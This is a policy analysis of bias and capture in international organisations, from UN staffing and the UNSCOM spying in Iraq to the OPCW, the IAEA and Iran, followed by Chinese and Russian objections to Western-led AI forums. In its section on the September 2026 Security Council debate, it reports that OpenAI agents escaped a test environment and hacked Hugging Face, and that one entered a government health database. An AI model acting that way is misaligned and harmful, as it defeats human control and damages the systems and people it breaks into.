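The best long-run data come from UN yearbooks and cover about 80 of the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat each year from 1947 to 2007. Two economists compared each country's share of these posts with its share of the world's population. Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland were the most over-represented. The United States was also over-represented, while China was heavily under-represented.

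They then used a statistical model to see what helps a country win posts. To account for the Charter's demand for competence and integrity, they included each country's number of university graduates and freedom from corruption. Spending on diplomacy was the most reliable predictor. Democracy, wealth, military spending and foreign aid also helped, but less consistently. Governments can therefore gain posts by investing in diplomacy, as China later did, so winning them is not in itself a sign of cheating.

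Rich Western states have been more successful than China at holding on to posts. In 1965, Western Europe and countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia had 18 per cent of the world's population and 41 per cent of the senior posts. By 2005 they had 13 per cent of the population and 45 per cent of the posts, so their share of posts had risen from about 2.3 to about 3.5 times their share of the population. The American share of posts fell over the same period, mostly to the benefit of other rich democracies.

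Population is only one possible basis for judging a country's share of posts. The UN's own staffing targets for each country give the most weight to dues, which would justify more posts for rich states. By those targets, China was still under-represented in the Secretariat in the early 2020s, because its dues had risen faster than its staff numbers. The yearbook data also stop in 2007, before the elections that alarmed Washington. An over-represented country has had more opportunities for influence, but the data count only posts and do not record whether the holders used their positions to serve their governments.

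In a separate data set of more than 1,600 senior officials posted to the UN system between 1950 and 2022, populist governments were more likely than others to appoint people who were underqualified or had close party ties. Powerful countries accounted for almost all of the effect. The proposed explanation is that weaker states need skilled officials to gain anything from an organization, while powerful states have more room to reward loyalists. If this is right, the most influential governments are also the most tempted to send partisan staff, and an AI body could expect the same from its strongest members.

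Courts provide better evidence of home bias because judges cast votes that researchers can compare. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in 2005 that judges at the International Court of Justice voted for their home state about 90% of the time when it was a party, compared with about half the time for a party to which they had no such tie. States may choose to litigate when they have strong cases, which would raise the home-state figure somewhat, but that alone can hardly explain so large a gap. A state without a national on the bench can appoint a judge for the case, so the two sides' biases often cancel out.

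Erik Voeten's 2008 study of the European Court of Human Rights found less cause for concern, with no sign that cultural or geopolitical loyalties shaped the rulings. The judge from the accused country always sits on the case, but judges from former communist countries were more likely than others to find against their own governments. Voeten did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments more. This supports Hammarskjöld's worry about officials who depend on a government for their next job, and suggests that long terms without reappointment would help.

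These findings transfer poorly to staff. Judges vote publicly, and one judge among many rarely decides a case, but an official can drop a name from a guest list or a sentence from a draft and leave little trace. All of this research is based only on nationality and outcomes, so it cannot show whether a government gave an instruction, or whether an official was obeying the government or agreed with it, as Wu apparently did. Evidence about Chinese staff consists mostly of counts of the posts they hold and a few well-known cases, and Wu's became known only because he talked about it on television.

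## Weapons inspectors: espionage in Iraq, votes at the OPCW and Iran's quarrel with the IAEA

Most of the officials in those studies worked on drafts, budgets and appointments, but weapons inspectors enter a country's most secret buildings. A government that lets them in has to trust that what they see won't reach its enemies. People who want international inspection of AI developers usually cite the IAEA as a model, and sometimes the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) or the UN teams that disarmed Iraq. Iraq, Syria, Russia and Iran have all accused inspectors from these bodies of serving Washington, and in Iraq the accusation was largely true.

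### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them, and left the nuclear programme to the IAEA. UNSCOM had little money and few staff of its own, so governments lent it scientists and soldiers, often for only weeks or months, and kept paying their salaries. Borrowing was hard to avoid, because most people who can recognize a hidden weapons programme have worked for a government that had such a programme. The United States also supplied a U-2 spy plane, which American pilots flew over Iraq for UNSCOM.

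Iraqi officials moved documents and equipment to hide them from inspectors. In 1996 UNSCOM began eavesdropping on the radio traffic of the security units it suspected of organizing this. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who listened to them could learn about his movements as well as his weapons.

In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used the eavesdropping for its own purposes, and American officials told the New York Times that spies had served on the inspection teams. In March the Post described a separate operation. UNSCOM sent pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. According to the Post, American technicians hid equipment in this system that intercepted Iraqi military messages for about three years without UNSCOM's knowledge.

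American officials replied that they had been helping UNSCOM to uncover what Iraq was hiding. That may explain the early eavesdropping on the security units, though Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in August 1998, said that Washington later took over that operation and shared little of what it heard. The officials' reply cannot explain the relays, because UNSCOM did not know about them.

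In December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days, after UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating. The targets included Saddam's security units. Nobody has shown publicly how much the planners relied on UNSCOM's work, but Iraq could now argue that admitting inspectors meant admitting spies. It kept inspectors out for almost four years.

UNSCOM therefore supports the objection about partisan staff much more strongly than the UN agencies do. The United States only had to supply technicians whom nobody else supervised, and didn't need to win a vote or choose the chairman.

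UNSCOM made real discoveries despite the spying. Its inspectors found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals needed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. UNSCOM also listed weapons that Iraq could not account for, and many governments took this as proof of hidden stocks. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with more than a thousand people and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The group's final leader, Charles Duelfer, had been Butler's deputy at UNSCOM, but neither he nor the American government had a motive to understate Iraq's weapons.

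### UNMOVIC and one-way intelligence

In December 1999 the Security Council voted 11 to none to replace UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, so the UN Charter barred them from taking instructions from governments, and the UN paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue. UNMOVIC's head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but gave them nothing in return, an arrangement he called one-way traffic.

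These rules addressed UNSCOM's main weaknesses, which were who employed the inspectors and how information flowed. They could not change where inspectors had trained, and UNMOVIC still used American surveillance flights. They also could not prevent spying from outside. Blix said in 2004 that he suspected the Americans had bugged his office and home.

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them, but found no evidence that Iraq had revived its chemical or biological programmes. The IAEA, which had resumed its own inspections, told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States, the strongest member of the Council, did not want these findings and invaded anyway. The Iraq Survey Group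 later confirmed the main conclusions of both bodies.

### The removal of the OPCW's first director-general

The OPCW, based in The Hague, checks that the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed their chemical weapons and are not making more. In 2000 members re-elected its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, for a term due to end in 2005. In early 2002 the United States demanded that he leave, accusing him of mismanaging money and staff. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention. Iraq's membership would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was building a case for war.

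The United States failed to win enough votes on the OPCW's executive council in March. It then called a special conference of all members, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the 98 delegations that took part voted to remove him, but abstentions did not count toward the result. The United States paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, and the organization was already short of cash, which may explain why so many delegations abstained.

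Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful. The judges reasoned that a fixed term protects the head of an organization from political pressure, and that it could not do so if members could end the term whenever they liked. They awarded him his pay for the rest of the term and 50,000 euros in damages. By then the OPCW had a new director-general, and Bustani did not return.

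Bustani's dismissal fits the test for capture better than anything China did at the WHO. A majority broke the law in favour of the United States, which had openly campaigned for the result. But it was a single decision about one person and did not alter any technical finding, and the evidence does not show that Bustani's successor took orders from Washington.

### Naming the culprits in Syria

At first, the OPCW's inspectors in Syria could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had used it. From 2015 a joint UN-OPCW team assigned blame, finding the Syrian government responsible for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in November 2017.

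Britain then proposed that the OPCW identify the culprits itself, and a special conference agreed on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106, so it passed easily, though only about 42 per cent of the members voted for it. Russia argued that the majority had rewritten the convention and taken over a job that belonged to the Security Council.

The legal dispute is over whether the 2018 decision created a new power. An amendment to the convention fails if a single member votes against it, so Russia could have blocked one on its own. Supporters said they were only carrying out the OPCW's existing duty to make sure that members comply. Both readings are defensible, and the choice between them decided whether Russia had a veto. States that rely on a narrow mandate for protection have reason to worry about this kind of interpretation.

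The OPCW's new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, and later for an attack on Douma, near Damascus, that killed 43 people in April 2018. Russia called the Douma attack staged. It cited leaked documents from two former OPCW inspectors, including an engineering assessment that someone had probably placed the gas cylinders by hand. The OPCW replied that the two men had not seen all the evidence. In October 2020 Russia invited Bustani to address the Security Council on the subject, but most members did not support letting him speak.

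Independent evidence has mostly supported the OPCW. A separate UN inquiry concluded in 2018 that a helicopter had dropped chlorine on Douma. After President Assad's fall in December 2024, medical workers from the town told AFP that his officials had pressured them to deny the attack, and the new government agreed to help inspectors look for weapons that Assad had not declared. The OPCW team also blamed the Islamic State for a mustard gas attack in 2015, so it did not fault only Assad's government. The OPCW could have handled the dissent better by publishing the engineer's assessment with a detailed answer, because secrecy made a weak case against its findings look stronger.

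Russia's conduct weakens its complaint about Western influence. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. A member state can therefore try to steal an inspectorate's information even if it has no sympathetic staff inside.

### Russia's lost council seat

The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council supervises its work. Russia sat on it from the start but lost its seat in 2023 with 65 votes, one short of the minimum, and failed to regain it in 2024 and 2025. In the election on 24 November 2026, Poland won 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, said that a state which uses banned chemicals as a weapon cannot oversee the treaty, Interfax-Ukraine's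 *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat* reported.

Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, blamed an "unfair voting formula" that made Russia's supporters vote for its rivals as well. His description fits the total of 274 votes, which is what 137 delegations would cast if each named two candidates for the two seats. In that case, the 46 delegations that chose Russia also voted for Poland or Estonia. Without those extra votes, Poland and Estonia would have had 91 each, still about twice as many as Russia.

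Tarabrin's other complaints are more serious. According to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*, he said that states with the same military and political commitments, by which he presumably meant NATO, would now hold more than a third of the council. Important decisions need the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28, so a group of 14 could block any of them but could not pass anything alone. He also accused the majority of changing a formula in the convention, which gives Eastern Europe five seats and says that one of them should "as a rule" go to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry. Russia considers that seat its own, but the words "as a rule" allowed the members to decide otherwise.

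### Seats for the most advanced states

The IAEA gives its strongest members more secure board seats than the OPCW does. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state from each of eight world regions not represented among the ten. This usually fills about 13 of the 35 seats, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can count on designated seats, so they do not have to campaign for votes as Russia does at the OPCW.

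A designated seat does not carry a veto. The 13 designated members, voting together, could block a decision that needs two-thirds, but most decisions on inspections need only a simple majority. The formula also creates disputes about which states count as advanced and which region a state belongs to. *A Negotiating History of the Composition of the IAEA Board of Governors* (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2026) traces these disputes and devotes a section to "arealess" states, which belong to no region and so cannot be elected to the board.

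### Refusing inspectors and protecting secrets

A state can refuse any inspector the IAEA proposes, and need not prove that the person is a spy. Under rules from 1961, the director-general proposes a name and the state has 30 days to reply, according to the IAEA. If the state objects, then or later, the director-general must propose someone else. The director-general's only recourse against repeated refusals is to report them to the board. Iran's inspection agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974, works much the same way.

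The right to reject individual inspectors would have helped Iraq in the 1990s, when it could not refuse members of UNSCOM's teams. But it also lets a state remove the inspectors who know its programme best. In September 2023 Iran withdrew permission for several IAEA inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced group there, and Director General Rafael Grossi protested. Iran was allowed to object to individuals, but together the removals weakened the inspections.

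IAEA staff may not disclose confidential information, even after they leave the agency. A state can keep especially sensitive design documents in its own country, where inspectors may read them but not take them away. Confidentiality is harder to protect once inspectors report their findings to the board, as they must. On 13 November 2026 Grossi sent member states a confidential report on Iran that mentioned Tehran's demand for confidentiality. The Associated Press saw it the same day, and the Iranian news site Tabnak published the text. Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents years earlier, according to the agency's report of May 2025.

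### Iran and the IAEA since June 2025

Iran's mistrust deepened when Israel and the United States bombed sites that the IAEA had been inspecting. The main events were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds Iran in breach of its inspection agreement |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel, joined by the United States on 22 June, bombs nuclear sites |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation |
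| 9 September 2025 | Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| 20 November 2025 | The board demands information on Iran's uranium, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel begin a new war against Iran |
| 10 June 2026 | The board again demands access |
| 9 September 2026 | The board reports Iran to the Security Council |

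The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding of a breach to June 2026, but the chronology in Grossi's report puts it a year earlier. The June 2026 resolution did not include a referral, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

Mohammad Eslami, head of Iran's atomic energy organization, accused Grossi in November 2026 of passing information to Iran's enemies, as Anadolu Ajansı's *İran* reported. Iran points out that the board found it in breach one day before Israel attacked. The timing is suspicious but proves little, because the board had scheduled its meeting in advance and Israel could have timed its attack to follow the vote. The main enrichment plants were also publicly known, so Israel did not need a leak to find them. Grossi also did not give the attackers the justification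 they wanted. On 19 June 2025, during the bombing, he told CNN that the agency had "no proof of a systematic effort" to build a weapon, according to *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran's Adversaries* from Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet sympathetic to Tehran.

Iran has a better argument about unequal treatment. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* reported that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, contrasted the board's failure to condemn the attacks with the international condemnation of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor. Grossi did tell the board that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities break international law, so the bias, if there is any, lies more with the board's member governments than with the IAEA's staff. The charge is plausible, because it is hard to imagine the same governments saying nothing if Iran had bombed an inspected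 reactor in Europe.

The fear that inspections could guide new attacks is reasonable. President Trump threatened in October and November 2026 to strike Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site in Iran, and the American military offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said the request to visit bombed sites was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry", according to The New Arab's *Third US aircraft carrier arrives, Iran says tankers hit mines*. Even an honest inspector's report would show Washington what had survived, and confidentiality rules can't prevent this because the United States sits on the board that receives the findings.

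Other governments have good reason to want those findings. Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month but have not seen it since June 2025. They also do not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the war.

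In September 2026 the vote to report Iran to the Security Council was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China lost despite their designated seats, and they would also have lost under a two-thirds rule. But they are unlikely to let the Council act on the referral, since each can veto a resolution there.

By late November neither side had changed its position. In recent months inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel and holds few secrets. Al-Manar, the television channel of Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah, reported in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* that the three countries had told the board that full inspections depended on an end to the attacks and credible assurances that they would not resume. Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters in *West presses Iran at IAEA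 to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had accused Tehran of "stonewalling". Najafi said Iran would judge each inspection request separately and reconsider which inspectors to admit.

The IAEA's record before the war was mixed but improved over time. It missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme in the 1980s, partly because it mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. Its conclusion that Iran's organized weapons effort ended in 2003 matches a 2007 American intelligence assessment, though the two relied on some of the same information. Nobody can independently check the current position. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the IAEA says only that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. The IAEA cannot rule this out because it lacks access, so its statement would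 be true even if Iran had moved nothing.

### Why the great powers stayed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognized nuclear powers to accept IAEA inspections, although they volunteer some civilian sites. This exemption has probably mattered more than their seats on the agency's board. They help supervise inspections that mainly burden other states, and many non-nuclear states resent this.

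The board seats have been useful as well. In September 1982 the IAEA's General Conference rejected Israel's credentials, and the United States walked out and suspended its participation. It came back within months, after the agency confirmed Israel's membership, to a board on which its place was secure. The 66 organizations that Washington decided to leave in January 2026 did not include the IAEA.

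The Chemical Weapons Convention offers fewer privileges, since its inspections apply to the United States, Russia and China too. The US Senate approved it in 1997 on the condition that no samples leave American territory for testing, and a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that threatens national security. These exceptions made membership easier to accept but gave other states an excuse to demand the same. Any member can also request a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has.

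Russia remains in the OPCW despite losing four council elections and the vote on Syria. It can still speak and vote at the annual conference, and leaving would look like an admission that it has chemical weapons to hide. The OPCW's findings also do it little harm as long as it can veto punishment in the Security Council.

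## How China and Russia see Western-led AI forums

China and Russia can each veto UN Security Council resolutions, but they have no vote in most of the forums that Western governments have set up to agree on AI policy. They accuse a group of rivals of using these forums to write rules that everyone else will have to follow, a complaint similar to the American one about the UN.

### Who may join

| Forum | Who takes part | China | Russia |
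|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles (2019) | 38 members, plus other states that choose to adhere | Outside | Outside |
| Global Partnership on AI (2020, part of the OECD since 2024) | States that the members admit | Outside | Outside |
| G7 Hiroshima process (2023) | Seven rich democracies and the EU; others can join a "Friends Group" | Outside | Outside |
| AI summits (Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026) | Whoever the host invites | Signed at Bletchley and Paris, but not at Seoul | Not invited to Bletchley |
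| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | 46 members, the EU and 11 other states negotiated it | Outside | Outside |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU | Outside | Outside |

Russia is absent from these forums mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. The other members of what was then the G8 suspended it in 2014 for annexing Crimea, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, expelled it in March 2022 for invading Ukraine. China has never belonged to either. Both governments have nevertheless accepted some of the same ideas through the G20, which endorsed AI principles in June 2019 that draw on the OECD's.

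The Council of Europe's convention, a binding treaty on AI and human rights, is the hardest forum to enter. Once it is in force, a state that did not help negotiate it can join only if all existing parties agree to invite it. One European government could therefore keep China out. The rule may never matter, since China has shown little interest in a treaty that would bind it on human rights.

The summits are much more open. Britain invited China to Bletchley despite objections at home, including from the former prime minister Liz Truss. A Chinese vice-minister attended, and China signed the final declaration with 27 other countries and the EU. Alibaba and Tencent also attended. On the second day, however, a smaller group without China agreed on a plan for governments to test new models before release. The network of safety institutes grew out of this work, also without China.

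### The 118 states outside

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the 39-member advisory body that proposed the UN's AI panel, found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, or 61 per cent, took part in none of seven leading initiatives on AI governance. Most were developing countries. Seven states took part in all seven initiatives.

The advisory body chose initiatives outside the UN that span more than one region: the OECD and G20 principles, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention. It counted a state as a participant if the state had endorsed the text or, for the convention, helped to draft it.

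The finding that seven states took part in every initiative is not very informative, because the sample included a G7 statement that only G7 members could join. The count of 118 states that took part in none is more informative, but the sample excludes the UN itself and regional work such as the African Union's AI strategy, and adding initiatives could only lower the count. The count also stops in 2024, before about 60 countries signed the Paris declaration, so the current number is probably smaller.

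The count also does not separate states that the organizers kept out from those that never tried to join. Any government can ask to adhere to the OECD principles, but a small foreign ministry may have nobody to follow the subject. Such a state may need money and trained staff more than an invitation.

China and Russia are not among the 118 countries that took part in none of the seven initiatives. China took part in two (the G20 and Bletchley) and Russia in one (the G20). The figure of 118 is good evidence that poor countries had little part in writing the early texts on AI. It does not show that China or Russia was treated unfairly, although both present themselves as speaking for the 118.

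### The Chinese argument

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, the basic statement of China's position, in October 2023. In the text published by the Chinese Consulate General in Sydney, China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", technological monopolies, and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions and export controls. It supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. International Business Times reported that the United States had announced new limits on sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China the day before Xi's announcement. The timing may be a coincidence, because Xi was speaking at a long-planned conference.

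According to *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, the Initiative's language on safety mirrors American and British proposals for testing models and managing risk. Beijing therefore objects to who decides how to respond to AI's dangers, rather than to the claim that AI is dangerous.

In October 2024, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, accused some countries of stretching the idea of national security to suppress foreign technology companies and of organizing "small circles" to exclude particular states, according to KBC's *Chinese envoy urges balance between tech development and security*. He said their real aim was to protect a monopoly. He also used the phrase "small yard and high wall", a play on "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's description of strict controls on a few sensitive technologies. That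 December, he told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI (Zhang, 2024, *AI is not a cake for a small group of people*).

In July 2025 China published an action plan, three days after an American one. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), as published by the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, calls AI an "international public good" and ties AI governance to the UN's Global Digital Compact. China argues that every state has an equal right to develop AI, so only a body that includes every state can legitimately restrict it.

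### The Russian argument

Russian officials also want AI discussed at the UN, but they put more weight on sovereignty. At a Security Council debate in December 2024, Russia warned against imposing Western-led rules, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. In July 2026 Alexander Alimov, a deputy foreign minister, said that governments must discuss AI in the UN and not in "closed formats", because only the UN could guarantee sovereign equality and non-interference in states' internal affairs. Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026) reports his remarks and adds that Russia had supported the creation of the Global Dialogue. The Assembly created it without a vote, so there is no voting record to check this claim against.

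Russia's draft resolution of November 2026 turned this into its clause against monopolization. CNews, a Russian technology news site, reports that Western delegations objected most to the parts on sharing technology and helping poorer countries develop. Its account relies on Chumakov, the Russian envoy who promoted the text.

Read literally, the clause would cover China as well as the United States, since those two countries have the most capable AI companies. China voted for it anyway. Beijing presumably does not regard itself as part of the monopoly, and it can point out that Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download. But nothing in the clause would require those companies to keep doing so.

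### The Security Council debate of 23 September 2026

France called a meeting on the most advanced AI systems during its presidency of the Security Council in September 2026. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the first Council meeting focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

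Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any new global authority. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he called proposals for one a "globalist scheme of control" and told other governments to regulate on behalf of their own people. He accepted international dialogue, but Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted cooperation limited to sharing good practice.

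Fu asked for nearly the opposite, calling on governments to build a consensus-based global system "as soon as possible", with technical standards and emergency plans, according to CNews. He again attacked exclusive circles that force countries to choose sides, and accused certain great powers of seeking "digital hegemony", the Hong Kong news service etnet reported. He named no country, but President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

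Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, argued that Western states dominate the Security Council and could use it to impose a self-interested approach on everyone else, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. He wanted specialized forums to handle AI, with computer attacks going to a UN body on information security and autonomous weapons to a group of government experts in Geneva, which had agreed on a report that month. He wanted any wider dialogue to be between states, include all of them and work by consensus.

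At a UN meeting on AI, the heads of two American companies disagreed with their own government. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common international standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported both speeches at length in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The speeches gave it a chance to show American executives as closer to Beijing's view than to Washington's. But Altman and Amodei did not endorse a UN regulator, and their proposals would also require China to let others check its models.

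The next day Trump received Xi at the White House, and the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents. China had denounced "small circles" of countries, but this agreement included only two. It was sensible because the two countries have the most capable systems and the most to fear from each other's accidents. The same reasoning can justify a ten-member safety group.

### Does the complaint hold?

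China and Russia are describing exclusion from Western-led forums, not capture. The G7 and the OECD follow the purposes their members agreed on, and no rival has taken them over. Exclusion matters when a group's decisions affect outsiders who had no say in them.

So far the effects on outsiders have been modest. The Hiroshima code is voluntary, the Council of Europe's convention binds only the states that join it, and a company in Shanghai can ignore the OECD principles without penalty. The rules could still spread if banks, insurers or large customers made compliance a condition of doing business, or if every exporter had to pass Western technical tests. Evidence that this was happening would make the Chinese case much stronger.

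Export controls hurt China, but none of these forums adopted them. The United States imposed its chip rules under its own law and persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chip-making machines. It could have done this without the Bletchley summit. Chinese officials combine their complaints about the controls and the forums because together they suggest a single plan, but the forums' membership lists are not evidence of one.

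There is better evidence for the charge that security is partly a pretext. An American order of July 2025 aimed to spread American AI abroad and secure continued technological dominance, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Giving the US Treasury a share of the revenue does not reduce any security risk from the sales. Still, a government can have both commercial and military reasons for the same rule, and advanced chips would be useful to China's armed forces whatever Washington's other motives are.

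China's own conduct also weakens its case against export controls. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and cited national security. China mines and refines most of the world's supply, but it would be unlikely to accept that the restrictions were a pretext for protecting a monopoly. Its case is therefore weak if China must judge its own controls by the standard it applies to others.

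The charge that the West uses these forums to write everyone's rules has also become less convincing as American policy has changed. According to CSIS, the United States endorsed the OECD principles, helped to found the Global Partnership and led the first General Assembly resolution on AI. The second Trump administration then refused to sign the Paris declaration, as did Britain, while China signed it. India, which belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, co-chaired the Paris meeting and hosted the next one in New Delhi, so the summits are now less Western-led than when they began.

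Repkin's complaint about the Security Council is even weaker. In 2026 only six of the Council's fifteen members belonged to NATO, three fewer than the nine votes it needs to act, and Russia has a veto. Developing countries are under-represented on the Council, but Russia was willing to rely on it in 2018, when Russia argued that only the Council could blame a state for a chemical attack. Repkin also accused Western states of holding closed summits on military AI without most developing countries. But Kenya and Singapore helped to host the 2024 summit in Seoul, and more than 90 governments sent representatives.

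### What China and Russia gain from the UN

Beijing describes the UN as the fairest place to govern AI because every state has a seat. It is also a place where China usually wins. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries to use AI. Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, reports that it had more than 140 sponsors and passed by consensus, with American support. (This explains the figure of 140 that Russian media later set beside the vote on Moscow's draft. It counted sponsors, and there was no roll call.)

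The majority that backed China's resolution was also willing to follow the United States. China and more than 120 other states had co-sponsored the American resolution of March 2024. Many governments joined China's resolution because they want training, computing power and technology, and they would probably support the same offer from Washington.

Even so, the episode gives the United States some reason for caution. Washington supported the Chinese resolution, which has no legal force and calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day the Assembly adopted it, Fu used this passage to criticize a proposed American rule on investment in Chinese technology.

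China and Russia's preference for rules made only by governments also serves their own interests. In a forum for states alone, a government speaks for its companies, its scientists and the people it monitors, and none of them is there to contradict it. The Bletchley summit included researchers and civil society groups alongside ministers. A fair objection to that model is that it also included the companies the ministers hoped to regulate.

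UN forums also admit companies. Microsoft and Meta both spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025, according to CSIS, while the American government stayed away. China praised the launch, so its preference for state control has limits, at least when a meeting cannot make binding decisions. The larger gap in UN participation is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but has no seat because Beijing keeps it out. A system that China calls open to all would exclude the government with the most direct authority over the supply of AI hardware.

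Russia and China also treat consensus as negotiable. Repkin insisted on it in September, but two months later Russia, with China's support, put its own draft to a vote over the opposition of 57 governments. Both would probably insist on consensus again wherever they expected to lose a vote. The United States acted similarly when it supported the OECD and then rejected UN bodies that it could not steer.

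### Chinese scholars and joint safety work

Some of China's leading AI scholars have gone further towards cooperation than its diplomats. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, has met with Western scientists since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, have also taken part. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare agreements for AI emergencies and to fund independent research on how outsiders can verify that developers keep their promises.

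Yao, Zhang and Xue also signed *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a May 2024 article in *Science* led by Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's AI panel. They argued that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if necessary. This would require more of states than anything in China's Initiative or its action plan. It would apply to Chinese laboratories as well as American ones, so it can hardly have been meant to hold China back.

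These scholars' views are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept, since they cannot commit the government and those who attend such meetings are the most interested in cooperation. But Yao is not a dissident, and Xi wrote to him in June 2024, three months after the Beijing meeting, to praise his teaching. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, so the network has a Chinese body it could invite. The network's members could start with tests that reveal few secrets, such as whether a model obeys an instruction to stop, and keep work on weapons and cyberattacks among themselves.

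## China's World AI Cooperation Organization: the same three questions put to its treaty

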